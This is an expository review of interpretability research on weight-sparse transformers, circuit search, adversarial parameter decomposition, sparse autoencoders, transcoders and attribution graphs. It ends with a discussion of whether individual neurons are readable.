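Drori's main concern was that the search might assemble a circuit that the full model doesn't use. One task was to continue phrases such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

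The circuits for real tasks also differed from the models they were pruned from. In one model, an attention head attended mainly to the name, but in the pruned version it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining value channels were nearly inactive except at names. Another node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

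The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next pronoun should match the first name. The search used only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The complete model can't have relied on this shortcut, because it was right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender. Of 100 searches, 77 produced a circuit that met the target, and many of those circuits almost always failed on same-gender prompts.

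The rescaling step in each layer causes part of the trouble. Turning off most nodes weakens the residual stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger and helped with same-gender prompts in only one of the two models tested.

Drori had also set the discarded nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have been more faithful, although even the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. These results therefore don't show that the string circuit is wrong, and Drori criticizes the search, not sparse training. A commenter on the post proposed a tougher test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on. The successful prediction about long lists partly answers Drori's concern, but only for the bracket circuit.

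### Explaining weights without choosing a task

Researchers could avoid the search if they could explain the weights directly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, using random samples of nonzero weights from MLP layers. They set one sampled weight to zero at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short tests to describe those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

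To score a test, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the test applied. Recovery is the share of the damage that this undid. They also restored the weight only where the test did not apply, and called the share undone this time the inverse. The score is

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

If recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2, the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best test scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the tokens. The strictest version requires the average score over ten new text samples to pass reliably.

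| Model | Text used to write the test | One new sample | Ten new samples, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small public dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest to compare because they were trained on the same stories. The study also comes closer to measuring coverage than the work on circuits does, since nobody chose the weights for their simplicity. Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled failed the strict version. Some of them may have roles that the tests couldn't express, because most tests involved a single token or its neighbours. Using a different language model to write the tests changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models.

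A passing test shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights matter in different cases, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. An analyst who knows all this still has to work out what the network does with the neuron's output.

### The cost, and what carries over to dense models

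Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, before anyone starts interpreting them. Shah had thought even a hundredfold increase would be prohibitive. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but never close it. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered weights don't form. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise.

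Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. DeepSeek-V4 activates roughly a thousand times as many parameters for each token.

Analysts' time is less of a problem if behaviours are simple. At a day each, 10,000 behaviours like closing a string would take about 40 person-years. But in a comment on leogao's post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably takes much more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, even on optimistic assumptions, and think reading them may require automation.

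Because sparse models are unlikely to reach the frontier, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with bridges that translate activations in both directions before each attention and MLP component. The training rewards accurate translation, and also rewards hybrid forward passes, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

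In two experiments with four-layer models, the researchers changed one node in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. When they altered the node for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. Altering a node that distinguishes "while True" from "return True" made the dense model more likely to write a colon, though by less. The bridges therefore carried over individual features, but neither experiment shows that the dense model follows the same steps as the sparse circuit, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Drori also trained sparse models with bridges to a dense one, but did not use the bridges for any of the results.

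Without bridges, there is little reason to expect the circuits in dense and sparse models to match. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse models to choose the next step in simple logic proofs. The most important groups of connections in the dense model and in one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero had an overlap score of 0.163, against 0.155 expected by chance. In one example, both models followed roughly the same route but used different components.

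It may be cheaper to make a trained model's connections sparse than to train a sparse model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few connections in and out. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and then trained the nonzero values a little further. The resulting model predicted text as well as one trained to be sparse from the start, with less than 1 per cent as much training text. But only about 68 per cent of the weights in each model were zero, compared with 99.9 per cent in the sparsest OpenAI models. In Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix.

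### Are small circuits modules?

The string circuit isn't a structural module, because 32 of the 41 edges on its main components play no part in closing strings. The bracket circuit is even less separate: its simplified form has 4 edges, but its channels have 283. Neither circuit is clearly a functional module, since Gao and colleagues report that nodes in their circuits often have other functions, especially in circuits for the more complex tasks.

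Sheng and Fu ran a more direct test. Some of their proofs needed one rule and others combined several. The circuits for combined proofs included nodes that were in none of the corresponding single-rule circuits. In the models that had improved most on combined proofs, these extra nodes made up 16 to 34 per cent of the circuit on average. When Sheng and Fu removed them from a sparse model, accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99 per cent.

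These extra nodes behave somewhat like a functional module, but they are a problem for an analyst who hopes to explain simple behaviours one at a time and then combine the explanations. Even after understanding every single-rule circuit, the analyst would still have to explain the nodes that combine them. Twenty behaviours have 190 possible pairs, so if many pairs need their own nodes, the work could grow much faster than the number of behaviours.

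The circuits are small partly because researchers chose a task before tracing them. The main components of the string circuit have about ten edges each, as in the random network, and the channels of the bracket circuit have about 47. An analyst who followed every edge would soon reach much of the model. Choosing a task limits the trace to the few edges that the task needs, and needing only a few edges is closer to sparse use than to modularity. These circuits show that people can explain some behaviours of small networks without structural modules. The strong form of the claim is about what happens as networks grow, and weight-sparse models are not yet large enough to test it.

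Compact circuits may not require sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the weights dense but let at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer fire for any token. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories. A language model then described the neurons and used its descriptions to predict when they would fire. It was right 87 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for the neurons of a dense model that predicted text equally well. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to give the next token at least 95 per cent of its original probability, and the median was 12 neurons. But each of these circuits explains only one prediction, whereas a circuit from Gao and colleagues covers a whole task.

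Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, argues that sparse weights have the advantage of guaranteeing that interactions are sparse. If only the activations are sparse, the next prompt may activate different neurons that are densely connected. Gao and colleagues are also interested in combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts, which would bring back a form of modularity. They think that using only some of the experts for each token might let a model keep more connections without returning to superposition, and it would also make the model more efficient to run.

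## Can separable parts be found inside a dense network after training?

Weight-sparse training yields small parts, but the resulting model takes far more compute to train and run. Parameter decomposition instead leaves an ordinary dense network unchanged and expresses its weights as a sum of simpler pieces. Researchers aim for a sum in which each input needs only a few pieces and the rest can be switched off in any combination.

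The mixed converter shows what such pieces look like if we give it an extra layer. The first layer still computes km + kg and km − kg. A new middle layer does the multiplying, and the last layer takes half the sum of the two neurons as miles and half their difference as pounds. Each weight in the middle layer is then the sum of two numbers:

| Connection | Weight | Share for distances | Share for masses |
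|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron to first | 1.41 | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| First neuron to second | −0.79 | 0.31 | −1.1 |
| Second neuron to first | −0.79 | 0.31 | −1.1 |
| Second neuron to second | 1.41 | 0.31 | 1.1 |

Both jobs need all four weights, so masks that keep or delete whole weights, like those of Csordás and colleagues, can't separate them. Splitting each weight into two shares, one for each job, does separate them. When a query of 10 kilometres puts 10 on both neurons, the shares for masses cancel out at each neuron in the next layer. We could halve those shares or set them to zero, and the answer would still be 6.2 miles.

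Each column of shares forms a rank-one matrix, which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. The distance piece, for instance, reads the sum of the two neurons and adds the same amount to both neurons in the next layer. A matrix can be the sum of more rank-one pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, consider a larger example, in which a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. They argue that one direction in the space of all the weights still holds the fact. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output when the model relies on the fact, but setting them to zero along it should make no difference when the model doesn't. The direction would then be a functional module but not a structural one.

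### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues require the pieces of a decomposition to add up to the original weights. The network should use as few of them as possible on each input, and each piece should be as simple as possible. Their attribution-based method, published in January 2025, used gradients to estimate how much each piece contributed to the output on a given input. It then ran the network with only the highest-ranked pieces and trained those pieces to reproduce the original output. The method recovered the known parts of three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons.

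In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, listed three faults in this method and proposed a repair for each:

- Every piece was a full set of weights, so a thousand pieces took a thousand times the memory of the network. The stochastic method uses rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.
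- Researchers had to choose in advance how many pieces an input should use, and the method worked only for a narrow range of choices. The stochastic method learns which subcomponents each input needs.
- Gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when someone removes a part. The stochastic method switches subcomponents off by random amounts and checks the output.

The method recovered the known parts of harder toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) then extended it to a toy transformer and part of GPT-2 small.

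In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire found two more faults when they decomposed a complete language model. First, training with random removal rarely tests the most damaging combination of subcomponents, so they could find supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose combined removal left the model performing worse than random. Second, some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when their input was positive and the other when it was negative. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for damaging combinations during training and penalises subcomponents needed for too many inputs.

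### How VPD works

VPD trains the subcomponents together with a second network, the causal importance function. The original model's weights stay fixed. Each training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The original model processes some text, and the importance function reads its activations. For every subcomponent at every token, it outputs an importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that the subcomponent should be removable there, and 1 means that it should not.
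2. Each subcomponent gets a mask, a number that multiplies it: mask = g + (1 − g) × r, where r lies between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.3, the mask can be anything from 0.3 to 1.
3. One set of masks uses random values of r. For another, an optimiser adjusts r to make the output as wrong as it can. This optimiser is the adversary.
4. The model runs with the masked weights, and training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce the total of five losses.

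Two of the losses measure how far the output moves from the original, one under random masks and one under adversarial masks. Both use the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The third loss is the sum of the importance values. Without it, the importance function could assign every subcomponent an importance of 1 and avoid all error. The fourth is the penalty on frequency, and the fifth penalises any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. That difference always has an importance of 0, so adversarial masks can remove it.

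The frequency penalty is meant to split subcomponents that do several jobs. Suppose one subcomponent does two jobs, each on 250 tokens in a batch and never both on the same token. The third loss counts 500 uses whether the jobs share a subcomponent or have one each, so it doesn't favor splitting them. The frequency penalty multiplies each subcomponent's number of uses, n, by log₂(n + 1), which gives a total of about 4,480 for the shared subcomponent and 3,990 for two separate ones.

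### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

A simpler method, which removes all the subcomponents judged unimportant together and checks that the output stays the same, can miss important parts that cancel each other. In the original mixed converter, a query of 10 kilometres reaches the pounds output through two weights, which contribute 11 and −11. If we treat those weights as separate parts, deleting both leaves the answer at 0 pounds, while deleting only one changes it to 11 or −11. A test that only deletes both would count neither as important.

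VPD counts both as important, because the output must stay the same however far the adversary turns each one down. Training therefore penalizes the split, since every distance query then requires two parts unrelated to distances. It favours a single part containing both weights, which can be left out of distance queries.

Bushnaq and colleagues have a broader reason for the strict test. They want explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the model. Suppose the set of subcomponents A accounts for the output on one input, x, and the set B does so on another, y. Running the model with both sets switched on should then give nearly the same outputs as before:

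output on x with A ≈ output on x with A and B together
output on y with B ≈ output on y with A and B together

If this holds, an analyst can explain how the model processes individual sentences, then combine those explanations into an account of, say, how it closes brackets. If it fails, each explanation is valid only for its own input, and the work grows with the number of inputs instead of the size of the model.

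They show how it could fail with a decomposition that is useless by design. It has one piece for each text in the training data, which makes the network give the right output on that text and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One last piece, with an importance of 0 on every text, makes the sum equal the original weights. The pieces add up correctly, every input needs only one of them, and removing all the others leaves the output correct. But the result is a lookup table, which someone could build without examining the network. Partial removal reveals the problem, because the piece for one text interferes when it is left partly on for another.

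The two tests can give very different pictures of the same behaviour. After "The princess lost", the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the subcomponents responsible, once with the adversary and once without:

| Search | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with only these | Probability under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
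| Without the adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. But the six predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, partly because the search left out computation that favours other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that finds subnetworks by learning masks, and they cite the study by Csordás and colleagues as an example. Drori's searches provide similar evidence, since they often assembled a shortcut that the complete model didn't use.

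The larger set is more trustworthy but much harder to read, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all of it. There is some evidence that such explanations overlap enough to be worth merging. When they changed the sentence to "The prince lost", the search kept 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the original 150 at the same positions. It kept the ones that respond to "lost" and dropped the ones that carry femaleness.

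### The parts of a small language model

The model, which Bushnaq and colleagues trained on a large mixed collection of text, has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six attention heads. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed live, meaning that their average importance was more than one in a million. On average, the model needs 205 of these live subcomponents, or 2.1 per cent, for each token.

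This reduces the number of pairs to check from about 50 million among 9,972 parts to about 21,000 among 205. But the 205 parts differ from token to token, and they don't reproduce the model's full ability.

The next table shows how well the subcomponents predict text without the remainder. The last column expresses the loss as a percentage of the original model's training time. A value of 10 per cent means that the decomposed model predicts text no better than the original did after a tenth of its training.

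| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

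The row for importance above 0 matters most for an analyst because it uses exactly the parts that the method marks as necessary, about 205 of them. The loss rises by only 0.23, but a model improves so slowly late in training that this undoes most of its progress. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10 per cent when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. They note that such comparisons assume the two models were trained with similar efficiency.

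VPD also takes a lot of computation. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give imply that the importance function has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the model. Multiplying parameters by tokens suggests that training the importance function took about twice as much computation as training the original model, not counting the masked runs. That is far less than the hundredfold or greater increase in computation for weight-sparse training, and it is needed only once. It is unknown whether the ratio holds for larger models, although Bushnaq and colleagues expect that the importance function will need to grow. In their announcement, as narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the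 largest DeepSeek-V4 model has about 24,000 times as many parameters as the one they decomposed.

### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which replace an MLP with a wider layer in which few units are active at once. When they replaced all four of the model's MLPs, VPD degraded its predictions less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting active parts, one of which was counting the parameters in use.

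The comparison favoured VPD because VPD learns from the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to imitate one layer at a time. The advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 when tested under their training conditions, whereas VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42.

The transcoders did much worse when the conditions changed. For those trained on the original model's activations at every layer, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when their input included the errors of earlier replacements. Those trained with the errors failed when given the original activations, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. VPD's result barely depended on the conditions. For an analyst, this stability probably matters more than the best score, since a part that works only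 alongside particular errors doesn't describe the original network.

VPD also does better than transcoders on feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one broad feature into many narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once in a million tokens each time. The number of transcoder features grew roughly in line with the number allowed. An analyst's workload should depend on the network, so a method can't measure that workload if it returns more parts whenever it is allowed more.

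The number of parts is stable, but the parts themselves vary between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD from different random starting points, the closest matches between runs had an average similarity of 0.48 in the direction they wrote to and 0.52 in the direction they read from, on a scale where 1 means identical. For subcomponents as a whole, it was 0.28. All of these are well above the values before training, but conventionally trained transcoders for single layers reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, two teams could accurately describe the same model in terms of different parts, and neither could easily reuse the other's labels.

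### Jobs that run across attention heads

Researchers usually treat an attention head as a unit because the architecture makes it one. A VPD subcomponent can span all the heads in a layer, and most query and key subcomponents do. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make each token attend to the tokens just before it. This effect is strongest in one head but also occurs in several others. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all these heads, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

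The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and a few common words, which draws attention back to the last boundary in the text. A more specialised pair connects verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", mainly in one head and less so in another.

So the architectural boundaries match the jobs poorly, much as Zhou and colleagues found with the experts in mixture-of-experts models. An analyst who went through this layer head by head would find several jobs in each head, with the same job recurring across heads. These examples may not be typical, though, because they all come from a layer with only 848 live subcomponents, fewer than a quarter as many as the first or last layer. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that VPD decomposed that layer badly.

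### Editing a part by hand

If the parts are real, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon that begins a face. They kept the direction it reads from and changed the direction it writes to, so that it now raised the probability of the letter "o". The edit used no training examples, and the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

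Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 examples, LoRA achieved a better trade-off between producing the "o" and leaving other predictions unchanged. With ten examples, LoRA was better on the text around the emoticon but worse on text in general. They describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model has several subcomponents that deal almost exclusively with emoticons. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports that results improved after its author restricted training to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. Both cases suggest that the descriptions are accurate enough to act on, at least where a subcomponent has one narrow function.

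### How well the parts survive an adversary

The adversary takes only a few steps at each stage of VPD's training. In the evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues let a fresh adversary take many more, still allowing it to turn down only what the importance function had marked as unnecessary:

| Adversary's steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
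| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means, roughly, that the altered model gives the tokens the original favours a bit less than half the probability the original gives them. A model that ignored its input and gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of less than 11. At 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is far higher than that, although the adversary has removed only parts that were supposed not to matter.

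Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness is too much to ask. Suppose a network holds a hundred idle circuits in superposition, and half add 0.1 to some neuron while the other half subtract 0.1, so their effects cancel. If an adversary removes all the negative ones, the rest add 5 to the neuron, which could easily drown out a real signal of 1. Most people would still call the circuits idle. Weak influences from outside a module caused the same problem in the calculation of how much work modules save.

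In the evaluation, the adversary must use the same values of r for every text in a batch. This keeps it from exploiting such noise, so any damage has to come from flaws that affect many inputs at once. The divergence still reached 40.2.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much robustness the adding-up argument needs. They suggest that a decomposition is good enough if it survives the removals that someone would actually make when studying or editing the model. That seems reasonable for editing. Merging explanations also requires less than worst-case robustness, because an analyst would switch on the parts that other inputs need, not the most harmful combination. The results for random masks are fairly encouraging, since switching on random amounts of the unneeded parts improved the predictions, but this is different from switching on the parts that a related sentence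 needs. A direct test would merge the explanations of many sentences and check whether the merged set still gave the right output on each.

The practical standard is harder to meet for safety work, because someone looking for rare, harmful behaviour may care about the very inputs on which parts marked unimportant turn out to matter.

### Do the parts interact?

Even when parts can be removed cleanly, an analyst must still understand how they work together. The diagrams that Bushnaq and colleagues drew for the princess sentence show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on that sentence. They don't give the rule by which one determines the other, and nobody could compute the model's output from them. These interactions are difficult to understand at the neurons in each MLP, where contributions from many subcomponents combine and pass through a nonlinear function, so one subcomponent's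 effect on a neuron can depend on what all the others are doing.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect most of these interactions to be weak. If one circuit retrieves which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another adds up months, interference between them would cause errors, so training should reduce it. They also roughly measured how often two subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, many of the strong interactions were within groups of subcomponents that tend to be active together. Much of the rest involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything.

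This resembles Simon's table of heat flows, and the few parts that reach across the whole layer resemble his exception for consumption. If the pattern holds up, the model is nearly decomposable in terms of its subcomponents, even though nothing in its wiring separates them. But the measurement is crude, because it doesn't record whether an interaction affects the output. The second layer also had many more strong interactions than the first.

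### Which kind of modularity does this need?

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a dense network into parts that span neurons and heads. They write that "Without modularity, networks simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units", but they call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, regardless of how it is wired. Their claim is therefore weaker than the quotation sounds on its own, because it doesn't require modular wiring.

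Their assumption is close to sparse use but a little weaker, because a network that needed 90 per cent of its parts on every input could fit their description without having sparse use. VPD does push for a small share, since it penalises every part that an input needs. To the extent that VPD succeeded on this model, the result therefore counts against the strong form and is compatible with the weak one.

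The statement is too strong if taken literally, even when "modularity" means varied use. Suppose everyone who uses the sorted converter enters both a distance and a mass. Both neurons are then used on every query, but deleting one doesn't affect what the other computes, so the network has separable parts even though their use doesn't vary.

Such a network lacks the evidence that VPD relies on. There are infinitely many ways to write the four weights in the extended mixed converter as the sum of two rank-one matrices. VPD can identify the split into distances and masses only because some queries need one matrix and not the other. If every query contained both, every split would need two pieces every time, and the importance penalty would not favour one over another. A comment on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that the method would have trouble with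 many circuits in one layer that are all active at every position of every prompt. VPD seems able to handle a few parts that are nearly always active. It isolated the query and key subcomponents for attending to recent words, which are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens.

A dense network could lack sparse use entirely, and the weights alone don't determine whether it does. The hundred-job mixed converter has sparse use when queries come one at a time, but not when people fill in all hundred fields. A network could also learn a single calculation in which every step affects every answer, as in cryptographic scrambling functions, where each digit of the output depends on every digit of the input. All of its parts would be necessary all the time, and splitting the weights differently would not make their use sparse.

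Language models are unlikely to be like that throughout. Text varies a great deal in what it requires of a model, and the capacity estimate in *Circuits in Superposition 2* suggests that sharing neurons helps only when few circuits are active at once. Some of what a model does may still depend on a large share of its parts. With 205 subcomponents per token, this model performs only as well as it did after 12 per cent of its training. The remaining improvement might come from a moderate number of parts that VPD missed or from thousands of tiny contributions, and only the second would be evidence against sparse use.

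Even if each token uses only a small share of the parts, that may not be enough. If the number of parts grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model a thousand times larger would have about 10 million. If each token still used 2.1 per cent of them, that would be about 205,000 parts, or 21 billion pairs. Checking those pairs at one per second would take more than 600 years for a single token. Analysts therefore need the number of parts used per token to grow much more slowly than the model, and a decomposition of one small model can't show whether it does.

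## Are readable neurons and features enough when their connections stay entangled?

In parameter decomposition, researchers look for parts of a network that an analyst can switch off without disturbing the rest. Most interpretability research has had the weaker goal of finding readable units, which don't need to form separable groups. A unit is readable if a short description accurately covers when it is active or what it adds. If readable units are enough, analysts could do without modules by describing every unit in a network and following the connections between them.

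The units can be the model's own neurons or features that researchers extract with a second network. Until recently, most of the field had given up on neurons.

### Extracting features

A sparse autoencoder starts from the assumption that features overlap in the neurons, and it tries to list them separately. Researchers record the activations, x, at one point in the model and train a second network on them. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix of weights, E, to get a strength for each of many features, and sets negative strengths to zero. Leaving out constants,

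f = max(0, E × x)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations. Each feature has a direction, d, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the strengths:

rebuilt x = f1 × d1 + f2 × d2 + f3 × d3 + ...

Training minimizes the squared difference between x and the rebuilt x, plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero for any one token. A person or a language model then reads the text where a feature is strongest and describes the feature.

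Suppose we apply this to the converter with three jobs and two neurons, and training finds the right three directions. A query of 10 kilometres gives readings of 10, −5 and −5. The encoder turns these into strengths of 10, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds both neurons exactly, so an analyst sees one clean feature instead of two mixed neurons. A query of 10 kilometres and 10 kilograms gives readings of 5, 5 and −10, which become strengths of 5, 5 and 0. The rebuilt activations are half the size they should be, and the missing half is the reconstruction error.

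In language models, this error has substantially reduced performance. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually lowered a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Following a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which may reduce performance further.

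A readable description is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders get similar automated interpretability scores on trained transformers and on ones with random weights. This is probably because even a random network responds differently to different words, so some of its features will fire on a recognisable kind of text. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

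Features have practical problems too. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, and features that change from one training run to the next, among known failures. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford University, notes that autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

### A graph for one prompt

An autoencoder identifies the features present at one point in a model, but it doesn't show how the model computed them. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Each of its features therefore has a direction it reads from and a direction it writes to, so researchers can calculate how much one feature contributes to another.

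An attribution graph sets out these contributions for a single prediction. Researchers build one roughly as follows:

1. They run the original model on a prompt and record its activations and attention patterns.
2. They replace each MLP with transcoder features. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the MLP's output, they add an error node to supply the difference.
3. They hold the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their recorded values, so that the contributions to each feature simply add up.
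4. They calculate the contribution of every active feature to every later one, and to the predicted token.
5. They delete the nodes and edges that contribute little, group similar features, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

Suppose feature B gets its input from three sources. Feature A is on an earlier token and has a strength of 4. An attention head puts 90 per cent of its attention on that token, and half of what it carries over lies along B's input direction, so A contributes 4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.8. Feature C, on the same token as B, has a strength of 3 and an overlap of −0.2 with that direction, so it contributes −0.6. An error node, which nobody can describe, contributes 0.8. B's input is then 2.0, and the error node accounts for a quarter of the total influence on B, ignoring signs (0.8 out of 3.2).

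When Anthropic's researchers introduced the graphs in 2025, pruning usually removed about nine in ten nodes and reduced the behaviour explained by a fifth, but a pruned graph often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Without error nodes, their replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model on about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

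Even a perfect graph would explain only one prompt. On another prompt, A might be just as strong while the head puts only 10 per cent of its attention there, and A's contribution would fall from 1.8 to 0.2. An analyst can't predict this drop from the first graph because it treats the attention pattern as fixed. The graph also leaves out every inactive feature, including any that would have blocked the answer if the prompt had contained "not". To describe the network, the analyst needs a rule for how the edges change across prompts. Without one, the work grows with the number of prompts, like the lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues used as a warning.

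### Were the neurons readable all along?

Features and transcoders are only necessary if neurons are too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are clean enough to study directly. Cammarata had previously helped persuade the field of the opposite.

Much of the original evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit with the same shape. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report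 in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the result look worse. In a version retrained at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

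The retrained networks also provide a more direct test of superposition. If running out of neurons makes a network combine unrelated things in one neuron, smaller networks should have more of these mixtures. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Small networks had coarser neurons, such as one covering many kinds of car, while larger networks had neurons for specific cars.

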